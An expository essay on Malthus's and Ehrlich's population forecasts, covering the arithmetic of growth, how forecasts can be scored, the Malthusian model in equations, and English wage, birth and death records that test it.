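# Predicting human progress from past trends, and the record of Malthus's and Ehrlich's population forecasts

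## What Malthus and Ehrlich forecast, and how a forecast can be checked

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, and Paul Ehrlich, an American biologist, wrote the two best-known warnings that population growth would keep humanity poor or starve it. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that population always presses against the food supply, so no society can keep all its members in comfort for long. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich declared the battle to feed humanity lost and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s. Since Malthus wrote, the world's population has grown about eightfold, and living standards have risen greatly, as measured by income, wages, poverty, life expectancy, height and hunger.

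People often confuse two questions about that history. One is why these forecasts failed, and the other is whether their failure is a reason to predict that living standards will keep rising. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a failed forecast is evidence about the method behind it and very little evidence about what will happen next. Expecting more progress because there has been progress is extrapolation, which means predicting the future by continuing a past trend, and it needs checking as much as any prophecy of famine does. Malthus wrote his essay against two men who expected progress to continue.

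### The quarrel of the 1790s

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary politician, wrote the book known in English as *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from an arrest warrant. It was published in 1795, the year after he died in a prison cell. In the last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he defended extrapolation as a method. He reasoned that people can foresee natural events with fair probability from experience alone, even when they do not know the laws at work, so a philosopher may do the same for history. But the philosopher may claim only as much certainty as the number, consistency and accuracy of the observations allow, a condition that many later optimists have dropped. On this basis he expected inequality to shrink between and within nations and human faculties to improve, and he concluded that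 nature "has fixed no limits to our hopes."

Condorcet asked whether improvement might end in "degeneracy and destruction" if each generation lived better and so left more descendants. He thought the danger was immensely far off, and trusted that by then people would feel a duty to give their children happiness and not merely existence. William Godwin, the English radical whose *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* appeared in 1793, was equally unworried. He looked forward to a society without government or great property, in which half an hour of manual work a day from each person would supply everyone's needs, and he thought population could grow for "myriads of centuries" before the earth ran short.

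Malthus was thirty-two when he replied. His essay grew out of a conversation about Godwin with a friend, by most accounts his father, and its full title names both Godwin and Condorcet. He accepted Condorcet's picture of what happens when population outgrows food, but disputed the date. He wrote that the time had long since arrived and that the pressure had been a constant cause of misery throughout history. He argued that unchecked population multiplies while food grows at best by steady additions, so something must always be holding population back. He called the forces that raise deaths, such as hunger, disease and war, positive checks, and those that lower births, such as late marriage and restraint, preventive checks.

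Malthus answered Godwin with a thought experiment about an ideal society where property is shared and everyone is fed. People marry young because nothing deters them, and their numbers soon double and threaten to double again. Food cannot keep up, the hungry start to take from one another, and the community brings back property and marriage to protect what is left. Malthus estimated that within about fifty years the society would again be divided into owners and labourers. Economists later turned this reasoning into the Malthusian model, in which land is limited and gains in output eventually lead to more people rather than higher incomes. In this model, invention and better farming can raise output, but they do not make the ordinary person richer in the long run.

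Malthus also attacked Condorcet's method. Condorcet had suggested that human life might lengthen without any assignable limit. Malthus replied that the sheep breeders of Leicestershire had been producing animals with ever smaller heads and legs, and although nobody could say at what size they would have to stop, it did not follow that they could breed a sheep with no head. A limit can exist even if nobody can locate it. This is a good argument against any claim that a trend will continue forever, but it doesn't help predict when the trend will stop, which was what he and Condorcet disagreed about. Malthus's own forecast required a limit that was already binding.

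### Ehrlich in 1968

Ehrlich studied butterflies before he wrote about population. He joined Stanford University in 1959. In 1964 he and the botanist Peter Raven published the paper that proposed co-evolution, the process by which a plant and the insects that eat it shape one another over time, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' notice of his death in March 2026. The general public had barely heard of him at the start of 1968, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. He then published a hastily written 95-cent paperback. By 1971 it had been reprinted 20 times and had sold more than 2 million copies, by The Conversation's count, and Ehrlich had become the first president of the campaign group Zero Population Growth.

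World population was then growing by about 2 percent a year. Harvests in poor countries had failed in 1965 and 1966, and the United States had shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India in 1966. Ehrlich attributed the rapid growth mainly to the success of public health. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, began spraying the insecticide DDT against malarial mosquitoes in 1946, and its death rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954, according to Ehrlich's 1971 revised edition. Births did not fall to match. He reasoned that growth had to stop eventually, either because people lowered the birth rate or because war, famine and disease raised the death rate. These are Malthus's two kinds of check. Ehrlich thought it was too late for the poor countries to avoid some of these deaths, and he demanded population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

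### How quantities grow

Both men argued from the arithmetic of growth. Under linear (or arithmetical) growth, a quantity rises by the same amount in each period. Under exponential (or geometric) growth, it rises by a constant percentage, so its doubling time never changes. That time is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage rate, or 70 years at 1 percent, 35 at 2 percent and about 17 at 4 percent. This rule works because a quantity growing by *r* percent a year for *T* years multiplies by about e^(*rT*/100), which reaches 2 when *rT* is 69.3, and 70 is easier to divide. Ehrlich explained the difference between the two kinds of growth with a town of 1,000 people, which would take 50 years to double if it added 20 people every year but only 35 if it grew by 2 percent a year, because the newcomers have children too.

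Hyperbolic growth is faster still, because its percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example below, all three series start at 100. The linear series gains 1 a year, the exponential series doubles every century, and the hyperbolic series follows 20,000 ÷ (200 − year).

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
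|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 150 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 175 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 190 | 290 | 373 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 300 | 400 | infinite |

All three curves fit the counts for year 0 and year 100 equally well, yet by year 150 the hyperbolic curve is 60 percent above the linear one. Real data are noisier, which makes it harder to choose between the curves. The long history of world population looks hyperbolic in Ehrlich's account, which gives successive doubling times of a million years, 1,000, 200, 80 and then 37 (corrected to 35 in a footnote). A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time, which no population can do. Even one that has fitted the past well must therefore stop fitting at some point, and the formula does not show when.

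### Prices, births and deaths

A real wage, or a real price, is one corrected for changes in the general price level. If a labourer's pay doubles from 10 shillings a week to 20 while the cost of a standard basket of goods rises from 5 shillings to 8, the pay buys two and a half baskets instead of two, so the real wage has risen by 25 percent. The same correction can turn a rise into a fall. If a metal goes from $1,000 a tonne to $1,500 while prices in general double, its real price has fallen by 25 percent.

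The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Statisticians calculate it by adding up the birth rates at each age. Suppose that this year one in ten women at each age from 20 to 29 has a baby, one in twenty at each age from 30 to 39, and none at other ages. The total is ten times 0.1 plus ten times 0.05, or 1.5 children. Replacement level, the rate at which a population replaces itself in the long run, is about 2.1 where mortality is low. It is above 2 because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. Where child mortality is high, replacement level is well above 2.1.

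A population can keep growing for decades after its fertility drops to replacement level, because the large generations already born still have children to come. This worried Ehrlich, who pointed out that more than 40 percent of people in the poorer countries were under 15. Half a century later, some governments have the opposite worry. In the Bloomberg column *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, Moss (2026) contrasts Ehrlich's fears with the very low fertility of Singapore, China, South Korea, Japan and much of Europe.

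The demographic transition is the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, with fast population growth in between. A country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per thousand people grows by 0.2 percent a year and takes 350 years to double. If medicine and better food cut deaths to 15 while births stay at 40, the doubling time drops to 28 years. When births later fall to 12 and deaths to 10, growth returns to 0.2 percent, but the population is now several times larger.

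Ehrlich understood why birth rates fall as countries industrialize. He explained that children on a farm provide labor and support their parents in old age, while children in an industrial country are expensive to raise and educate, so parents want fewer. In 1971 he wrote that there was "no sign" of a transition to lower birth rates in most poor countries. He added that even after such a transition the world would still face catastrophic growth, since the population of many rich countries was still doubling about every seventy years. Much of his forecast depended on that judgment about birth rates.

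### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, and it can be sound even when nobody believes the assumptions. A scenario is a story of what might happen. Ehrlich used all three, and critics who quote him sometimes confuse them. He calculated that 900 more years of growth would put 100 people on every square yard of the planet, land and sea, but this was a projection from an assumption that he himself called absurd. He also projected that Calcutta would have 66 million inhabitants in 2000 if current trends continued, "which they cannot". Census-takers counted about 13 million there in 2001, but this doesn't count against him because he had not forecast 66 million.

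It is harder to decide whether Ehrlich's three scenarios for the years ahead count as forecasts. Two of them end in nuclear attacks, and he described all three as "just possibilities, not predictions". In the next sentence, though, he said that they showed the kinds of disaster that *will* occur in the coming decades of famine. The most cheerful scenario assumed that as many as half a billion people would starve, and he challenged readers to invent a more optimistic one. Because he presented half a billion deaths as about the best anyone could hope for, the scenarios amount to a forecast.

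### Scoring a forecast

Ehrlich's view of his book hardly changed. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), he and his wife Anne judged the book's basic message even more important than it had been forty years earlier. Moss gives his verdict on the predictions in his title. The two judgments are hard to compare because a message is harder to disprove than a prediction. Scoring the forecasts fairly requires rules that do not depend on who applies them.

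A forecast should give a date, because without one a defender can always ask for more time. Condorcet forecast that European policy would "shortly" bring independence to the whole of the New World, and that the religions of the East faced a "speedy" downfall. Most of mainland Spanish America was independent within about thirty years, which seems to confirm the first forecast. The religions still exist, but a defender can say that their downfall is yet to come. Ehrlich, to his credit, named the 1970s, though the revised edition of his book extended the period to "the 1970s and 1980s".

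The outcome has to be measurable. Deaths from starvation are a poor choice because, as Ehrlich explained, statistics from poor countries are patchy, hungry people usually die of an infection first, and much starvation goes unnoticed. His minimum estimate of annual starvation deaths rose from 3.5 million in the first edition to 10 million in the second. He also predicted a substantial rise in the world death rate, which is easier to check because demographers estimate that rate every year.

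Next, the forecast needs to be compared with a simple baseline, such as "no change" or "the recent trend will continue". Suppose a country's death rate has been falling by 2 per thousand each decade and now stands at 14. An expert predicts 20 for the next decade, the trend line gives 12, and the outcome is 11. The expert missed by 9 and the trend line missed by 1. A forecaster who had said 12 would have been nearly right but would have added nothing to the trend line.

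A forecast should be judged by the conditions the forecaster stated in advance, not by any added afterwards. If someone writes that famine will come unless farmers adopt new seeds, and farmers adopt them, the absence of famine does not count against the forecast. This matters a great deal for warnings, because a warning may help to prevent the thing it describes. Ehrlich largely ruled out such conditions when he wrote that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

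Ehrlich also defended his book in its last chapter, "What if I'm wrong?", by borrowing Pascal's argument for believing in God. He argued that acting on the book would save the world if he was right, and would still leave people "better fed, better housed, and happier" if he was wrong. This may or may not be a persuasive reason to act on an uncertain danger, but it has no bearing on whether the danger was likely. It also assumes that the remedy would have no drawbacks, even though Ehrlich was prepared to use compulsion.

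Malthus's forecast is harder to check because he gave no date. He claimed to describe a pressure that operates in every age, so there is no single year in which to check it. Testing his claim means working out exactly what it implies for wages and population, then comparing that with the records.

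## Malthus's argument worked out as a model

Malthus made his argument in two versions. The first edition of his essay, a short book published in 1798, contains the famous arithmetic. He later admitted that he wrote the book "on the spur of the occasion". The 1803 edition was about four times as long, and in it he softened the harshest conclusion he had drawn from that arithmetic. *Parallel Chapters from the First and Second Editions*, an 1894 reprint, collects extracts from both.

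### The two ratios

Malthus began with two postulates, that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" is necessary and would remain nearly as strong as it was in his time. He aimed the second at Godwin, who had speculated that the passion might one day die out. If both postulates hold, people will go on having children whether or not there is food for them, so the outcome depends on how fast population and the food supply can each grow.

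Malthus took the natural speed of population growth from North America, where he saw almost nothing holding it back. Food was plentiful, people married young, and the population had doubled every twenty-five years, or grown by about 2.8 percent a year. In 1803 he listed faster cases, including a doubling in fifteen years in the back settlements and an estimate of ten years by the seventeenth-century economist William Petty. He kept the twenty-five-year figure because it was the slowest and therefore the safest.

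Malthus had no comparable record for food, so he asked what British farmers could achieve under the best possible policy. He thought they might double the island's output in the first twenty-five years, but that quadrupling it in fifty would contradict everything known about land. He therefore assumed that every twenty-five years they could add as much food as the whole island produced when he was writing. He considered even this too generous, because once farmers occupy all the fertile land, they can only improve fields already in use, and he expected each year's addition to be smaller than the last.

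The 1798 text applies these two ratios, geometrical for population and arithmetical for food, to the whole world:

| Years from start | Population if unchecked | Food at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 |
| 75 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 |
| 125 | 32 | 6 |
| 150 | 64 | 7 |
| 175 | 128 | 8 |
| 200 | 256 | 9 |
| 225 | 512 | 10 |

The table is a projection, not a forecast. Malthus did not expect 512 people to live on food for ten, because they could not survive on it. The gap between the columns shows how strongly something must limit population.

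Malthus based the population column on counts of a real population, and the food column on his own judgment of what land could yield. The American case counts against the food column, because a population that doubles every twenty-five years and eats well must also be doubling its food in that time. Malthus answered that new colonies have spare land and that fast growth soon uses it up. His argument therefore depends much more on the limited supply of land than on the particular ratios.

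A little over 225 years have passed since 1798, so the last row can be compared with what happened. World population has grown eightfold, which is three doublings rather than nine. If food had grown tenfold, as in the right-hand column, everyone could now eat a quarter more than people did in 1798. That would have been enough, although readers usually take the food column for the pessimistic part. Population grew much more slowly than in the left-hand column, and the dispute is over why.

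### Misery, vice and moral restraint

In 1798 Malthus argued that every positive or preventive check on population comes down to misery or vice. Hunger and disease are misery, and he thought that men who delayed marriage usually turned to prostitutes or affairs, which he considered vice. On this view, a society could escape famine only through more vice.

In the preface of 1803, Malthus wrote that he now thought there could be a check on population that was neither vice nor misery. He called it moral restraint and defined it narrowly as delaying marriage for prudent reasons while remaining chaste. He argued that if labourers generally did this, fewer of them would compete for work, wages would rise, and they would save money while they waited to marry. Squalid poverty would then disappear, except among a few people whose misfortunes no foresight could prevent.

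The 1798 essay presented poverty as a law of nature, but the 1803 edition made a large concession by treating it as partly dependent on when people marry. Malthus did not claim that restraint was common, and in a later note he wrote that he would be glad to find he had underestimated how common it was. He also condemned any practice that separated sex from childbearing, which he thought degraded women and weakened family affection. That left chastity until a late marriage as the only respectable way to have a small family.

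In both editions, Malthus also explains how population growth affects labourers. Suppose a country has enough food to support eleven million people comfortably, and its population rises to eleven and a half million before harvests improve. More labourers compete for the same work, so wages fall while food prices rise, and people put off marrying. But cheap labour also encourages farmers to hire more workers, plough new land and manure the old. Once the food supply catches up, labourers can afford to marry young again, and the cycle repeats. Malthus thought historians had missed these swings because they wrote about the upper classes. He added that money wages often stay the same while food prices rise, which hides the fall in real wages.

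### The model in equations

The first equation of the Malthusian model gives output per worker:

*y* = *A*(*X*/*L*)^*b*

Here *y* is income per person, *A* is the level of technology, *X* is the amount of land and *L* is the population, assuming everyone works. The exponent *b* lies between 0 and 1 and measures land's share in production. The larger *b* is, the more income per person falls as the population grows. If *b* is 0.5 and the population quadruples on the same land, total output only doubles, so income per person halves.

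Income falls because each extra worker adds less than the one before. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, gives the example of a farmer alone on fifty acres, who does best by letting cattle or sheep look after themselves. With a second worker the farm can keep milk cows, with several more it can grow grain, and with many it can become a vegetable garden. Each step raises output per acre but lowers output per worker.

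In the model, births rise with income because better-off people marry earlier and can afford more children, and deaths fall with income because better-off people eat better. At one income, *y\**, births equal deaths and the population is stable. Above *y\** the population grows, which lowers income, and below it the population shrinks, which raises income, so income returns to *y\** in both cases.

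Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, derive *y\** from the choices of parents. In their model each adult spends a fixed fraction of income on children. If that fraction is 30 percent and raising a child takes 30 bushels of grain, an adult who earns 100 bushels raises one child. This keeps the population level because each child in the model has a single parent. At 120 bushels the adult raises 1.2 children, and the next generation is 20 percent larger. So *y\** is 100 bushels, the grain needed to raise a child divided by the fraction of income spent on children, and it does not depend on technology or land.

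Now suppose that a better plough raises *A* by 20 percent, with *b* at 0.5. Income jumps by 20 percent at once, because the population has not had time to change. Parents then have more children. Income falls back to *y\** only when crowding has cancelled the whole gain, which requires the square root of the population to rise by 20 percent. Since 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.44, the population must grow by 44 percent. With the bushels of the last example, the path looks like this:

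| Generation | Technology | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plough arrives | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 131 | 105 |
| 3 | 120 | 138 | 102 |
| 4 | 120 | 141 | 101 |
| In the long run | 120 | 144 | 100 |

Several generations live better because of the plough, but the gain does not last. Ashraf and Galor write the formula with *A* inside the brackets, so on their scale a 20 percent rise in *A* raises the population by 20 percent, not 44. The difference comes only from how they measure technology.

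The return in the example is probably far too quick. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* that England before the Industrial Revolution took more than a century to recover even half of a population loss from plague.

### What the model predicts

The main prediction is that income per person stagnates while the population grows. A country with better technology or better soil will have more people per acre than its neighbours, but in the long run its people will be no richer. This can be checked against old records of wages and population.

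In the model, income also depends on birth and death rates. Anything that raises the death rate at a given income, such as war, plague or poor sanitation, makes the survivors richer in the long run, while peace and good hygiene make people poorer. Lower birth rates raise income too. They also lengthen life, because in a population of constant size the death rate equals the birth rate, and life expectancy is one divided by the death rate. Life expectancy is about 30 years with 33 births and deaths a year per thousand people, and 50 years with 20.

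In this model, moral restraint means that people have fewer children at every level of income. This raises *y\**, and the higher wage lasts for as long as the new habit does. The same logic explains why Malthus opposed a plan by the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who in 1800 proposed giving each labourer with three or more children half an acre for potatoes and grass for a cow or two. Malthus replied that this would reward early marriage and fill the country with people living on the cheapest food, as in Ireland, and that wages would sink to match. He added that a scarcity of potatoes would be far worse than a scarcity of wheat, because people who live on wheat can switch to barley or potatoes in a bad year, while people who already live on potatoes have nothing to fall back on. The famine that followed the Irish potato blight of 1845 bears out this last point, though it does not by itself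 show that the population principle is right.

Economists often call *y\** the subsistence income, which misleads people into picturing a whole society on the edge of starvation. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition income was at subsistence both times. Yet Clark estimates that an unskilled farm labourer earned the equivalent of about eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine in 1650, while two pounds a day would keep a labourer fit for work. The word "Malthusian" describes how population and income affect each other, not how poor people are, as *The Malthusian Trap*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out.

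The wheat figures also show a weakness in the model. If *y\** can halve in 250 years because habits and diseases change, a defender can explain almost any wage history by saying that *y\** must have changed. The model can be refuted only with separate evidence about births and deaths.

In the table above, the population grows ever more slowly and settles at 144, without a crash. Famine is possible, and Malthus described it as nature's last resort, but slightly more deaths and slightly fewer births are enough to stop growth in the model. A forecast like Ehrlich's, of hundreds of millions of deaths in a particular decade, requires further claims about how much food there will be in that decade and who will be able to get it. Someone could therefore accept the model and still reject Ehrlich's book, and the failure of his forecast is only weak evidence about whether the model described the world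 before 1800.

### The assumptions that could fail

The Malthusian result requires land to be both fixed and important to production. A country's acreage hardly changes, so as its population grows, farmers must use poorer soil or work the good soil harder. But land can become less important, which lowers *b*. Steam power had this effect because it let people get energy from coal instead of from firewood and working animals, which both needed land. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the population cuts income per person by 29 percent, and if *b* is 0.1, by only 7 percent.

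Technical change must also be slow. Population growth of *n* percent a year lowers income by about *b* × *n* percent a year. If *b* is 0.5 and technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, population growth of 0.2 percent a year cancels the improvement, and a small rise in income above *y\** is enough to produce that growth. But population can grow only so fast. If its maximum rate is Malthus's American figure of 2.8 percent a year, technology that improves by more than 1.4 percent a year will raise income without limit, even if people marry young and have as many children as they can. If *b* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.28 percent a year.

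Malthus had little reason to expect this. He and his contemporary David Ricardo, who did the most to spread the theory of subsistence wages, thought invention was sporadic and accidental. Clark thinks this view was compelling at the time because real wages in England did not rise between 1770 and 1817, even though the first machines of the Industrial Revolution were already in use.

The third assumption is that births rise with income. This makes income return to *y\**, but it no longer holds if richer parents choose to have fewer children, as they later did in one country after another. Higher income then slows population growth, and people keep the gains from each invention. Malthus came close to considering this. In 1798 he wrote that people hesitate to marry for fear of losing their place in society, and in 1803 he added that they worry about giving their children the education they had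 themselves. He treated these worries as limiting population growth at a given income, but didn't ask whether their effect might grow stronger as people became richer.

### Boserup's reversal

The Danish economist Ester Boserup (1965) argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* that population growth forces farmers to change their methods, whereas Malthus thought better farming came first and allowed more people to live. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two and leave it fallow for decades, because this yields the most food for an hour's work. As the population grows, they shorten the fallow, and then they have to weed, manure, plough and irrigate. In her account, farmers often know about these methods long before they use them, but take on the extra work only when they need the food.

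Up to this point Boserup and Malthus agree more than their reputations suggest. Malthus himself wrote that cheap labour encourages farmers to break new ground and improve the old. Farmers who get more from each acre by working longer hours are moving along the same curve as Clark's fifty-acre farm when it fills with workers, and their output per hour falls. Boserup differs from Malthus in claiming that population pressure also changes the curve over time, as harder work and denser settlement bring new tools, better organization and more specialized trades.

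The effect of population growth on income per person depends on how strongly technology responds to population. If *b* is 0.5 and the population doubles, income per person falls by 29 percent when technology does not respond. It falls by 16 percent if the doubling raises *A* by 19 percent, and does not fall if the doubling raises *A* by 41 percent. Boserup's evidence that farmers intensify under population pressure does not show which case is typical, because farmers intensify in all three.

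The economist Michael Kremer combined the two theories in 1993, in work that Ashraf and Galor describe. If a larger population produces ideas faster, and better technology in turn supports a larger population, then the growth rate of population rises in proportion to its size, which is called hyperbolic growth. Income can stay close to *y\** for a very long time, because population grows as fast as technology allows. But technology improves at an increasing rate, and there is a limit to how many children people can have. Eventually population can no longer keep up, and income starts to climb.

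## What wage and population records show about Malthus

Malthus published his theory in 1798, before anyone could test it properly. Britain held its first census in 1801, and historians have since reconstructed wages and population for earlier centuries, mostly in England, where many old records survive. If the theory is right, wages should rise when population falls, fall again as it recovers, and show no lasting gain.

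### English wages after the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 comes closest to an experiment, because it killed people for reasons that had little to do with wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it cut the population by 32 percent. More outbreaks followed, and by 1450 England had about half as many people as in 1300. The real day wage of an unskilled building worker rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440. Then the population recovered and the wage fell, and by the 1630s both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

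Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, found no trend in builders' real wages before 1800. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, found no trend between 1570 and 1850 in the wage series that economic historian Robert Allen compiled for London builders.

The fall in wages after 1450 does not by itself show that births and deaths responded to wages, as Malthus's model requires. Population may have recovered because plague became rarer, rather than because high wages led people to marry earlier and live longer. Wages would have fallen in either case, since more workers were sharing the same land.

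The series also depend on large assumptions. From 1540 onward, historians can estimate England's population from parish registers of baptisms, marriages and burials. For earlier years, Clark used manorial records and penny tithing payments, which show whether villages were growing or shrinking but not how many people lived in England. To estimate the total, he assumed that productivity did not change between 1520 and 1540 and worked backwards from wages. His totals therefore cannot be used to test whether productivity changed, so Bouscasse and colleagues kept his trend but estimated the total themselves.

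Estimating a year's income from day wages also requires knowing how many days people worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that the number fell sharply after the Black Death, recovered by the early seventeenth century and then kept rising. If they are right, a labourer's real income rose by only 70 percent between 1270 and 1440. Crafts and Mills joined Humphries and Weisdorf's yearly earnings to a later series and found no trend from 1570 to 1660, but growth of 0.45 percent a year after that. Since the population also grew, from 5.3 million in 1660 to 7.2 million in 1780, England may have started to escape the Malthusian model a century before Malthus described it. Earlier work by Clark and a co-author suggested that the number of working days changed much less, and historians have not settled the question.

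### Denser but not richer

Ashraf and Galor compared countries around the world in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 to see whether better technology and soil had made them more densely populated but not richer, as Malthus's model predicts. They measured technology by the time since most people in a country had taken up farming, because an early start gave a society longer to develop writing, crafts and cities. They used income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison and allowed for differences in continent, latitude and access to coasts and rivers.

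Across 147 countries in 1500, a 10 percent longer history of farming was associated with about 11 percent higher population density, and land that was 10 percent more productive with about 6 percent higher density. Only 31 of the countries have an income estimate for that year. Among them, a 10 percent longer history of farming was associated with about 14 percent higher population density but only 1.5 percent higher income, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. The pattern was the same in the years 1 and 1000.

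Some hidden advantage might have caused both early farming and dense settlement. To guard against this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region in prehistory. These species affected when farming began but should have had no other influence on population density thousands of years later. With this method, the estimated effect of earlier farming on density was roughly double their first estimate for all 147 countries. They could not repeat this check for income because they had too few countries.

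The finding about density is much firmer than the finding about income. The income estimate is based on 31 countries, and its margin of error is wide enough to include an effect nearly three times as large, though even that would be far smaller than the effect on density. Maddison's income figures for 1500 are also rough. The test would be circular if he had filled gaps by assuming that incomes were similar whatever a country's level of technology. He denied having done so, and the results changed little when Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data.

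### Did births and deaths follow wages?

The oldest English evidence comes from merchets, the fines that unfree tenants paid their lord for permission to marry off a daughter. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2011), in *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Pre-industrial England*, counted these fines on the Bishop of Winchester's manors from 1269 until the Black Death and compared them with wheat prices. When the price of wheat rose by 10 percent, the number of small fines, paid by poorer families, fell by about 5 percent over the next two years, while the number of large fines rose by about 4 percent. They suggest that expensive bread forced indebted smallholders to sell land, which better-off neighbours bought so that their children could marry. Malthus had described the fall in marriages among the poor but not the rise among the better-off.

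Bad harvests also killed people. On the same manors, a 10 percent rise in the price of wheat raised the number of inheritances, a stand-in for deaths, by about 2.5 percent that year and by nearly as much the next.

Parish registers let economists estimate both checks directly for the years after 1540. The usual measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. If Malthus was right, the elasticity with respect to real wages should be positive for births and negative for deaths. Nicolini (2006), in *Was Malthus Right?*, used national totals from 1541 to 1840. Kelly and Ó Gráda analysed 404 parishes separately, which gave them thousands of observations, whereas a national series has one a year. Crafts and Mills used national totals, but their equations also let the effects of a bad year carry over into later years.

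| Estimate | Period | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolini | 1541–1640 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Nicolini | 1641–1740 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Nicolini | 1741–1840 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Kelly and Ó Gráda | 1539–1600 | 0.40 | −0.68 |
| Kelly and Ó Gráda | 1601–1650 | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| Kelly and Ó Gráda | 1651–1700 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Kelly and Ó Gráda | 1701–1750 | 0.51 | −0.59 |
| Kelly and Ó Gráda | 1751–1800 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
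| Crafts and Mills | 1570–1760 | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Crafts and Mills | 1761–1850 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

Almost all the estimates show births rising and falling with wages, as Malthus expected, but the size of the effect varies widely. A 10 percent fall in wages before 1750 cut births by 4 or 5 percent according to Kelly and Ó Gráda, and by about 1 percent at most according to Nicolini. Crafts and Mills's estimate for the years before 1760 rises from 0.80 to 1.44 if they use Clark's day wages instead of yearly earnings.

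Researchers agree more widely that the link between wages and deaths had faded by the time Malthus wrote. Nicolini concluded that it disappeared during the seventeenth century, and that births had stopped responding to wages before 1740. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2010), in *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, found that the link between wages and deaths had weakened considerably by 1650, although it lasted another century in London. The strong response in the first half of the eighteenth century is an exception, which coincided with severe food crises around 1730 and 1740. Crafts and Mills find no reliable effect of wages on deaths after 1760, but they think births kept responding well into the nineteenth century.

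The elasticities also determine how fast wages would return to their old level after a shock. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. This weak response made recovery from plague slow. Half of the effect on wages remained after 116 years, or after 354 if people always worked the same number of days. Crafts and Mills's larger elasticities imply a far quicker return. They calculate that half of any disturbance after 1760 would have vanished in 26 years, and the same formula gives about six years with their figures for 1570–1760. Six years is very hard to reconcile with the long fall in wages after 1450, and their estimate of how much population growth lowered wages is imprecise, so the slow estimates are more believable.

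If the slow estimates are right, Malthus was right about the direction of the effect but greatly overstated its strength. With such a weak response, a country's income could stay well above its stable level for many generations, and modest technical progress could hold it there. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of only 3 percent a decade would eventually have doubled the real wage in pre-industrial England.

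### When English productivity began to grow

To find out when technical progress began, Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death to separate its effect on wages from the effect of population. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, real wages rose by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in population. They left out the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. Given this relationship, any wage higher than the population would predict counts as a gain in productivity. For example, if England had 10 percent more people than in 1300 and the same real wage, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent, because the extra people should have lowered the wage by about that much.

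By this method, productivity did not grow at all between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. A simpler version of the calculation gives 4 and 19 percent a decade, because it attributes to productivity some growth that came from more machinery and buildings and from the declining importance of land. The date when growth began is also uncertain. In the simpler version, 1600 is the most likely date, but there is only a 60 percent chance that growth began before 1640.

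Other scholars disagree about when productivity began to grow and by how much. Clark's 2005 article put the start around 1640. His later estimates, built from wages, rents and interest rates, show productivity no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the gap between his estimates and theirs to a mistake in his 2010 series, which contains a false drop of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Clark corrected it in 2016, but his series still differs a good deal from theirs. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that income per person was already rising slowly from 1270.

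Crafts and Mills estimated that England's population could grow by about 0.4 percent a year before 1760, and 1.5 percent afterwards, without lowering real wages, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. Dividing the productivity growth rates from Bouscasse and colleagues by land's share in production gives similar results, a little under 0.4 percent a year for the earlier period and about 1.6 percent for the middle of the nineteenth century. This is not independent confirmation, because both teams used much the same records, but their methods were quite different.

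### After 1798

Malthus took his best-known figure, a population doubling every twenty-five years, from the United States, where it fit well for about a century. The first US census counted 3.9 million people in 1790. Four doublings make 63 million by 1890, and the census that year counted 63 million. Starting from the 5.3 million of 1800, the rule predicts about 85 million for 1900, when the census counted about 76 million. Some of this growth came from immigration and annexed territory, so Americans were not having children quite as fast as the match suggests. The rule failed in the twentieth century, predicting almost 1.4 billion Americans for 2000, when the census counted 281 million. Growth slowed even though the country had plenty of food, which is hard to explain if food is what limits population.

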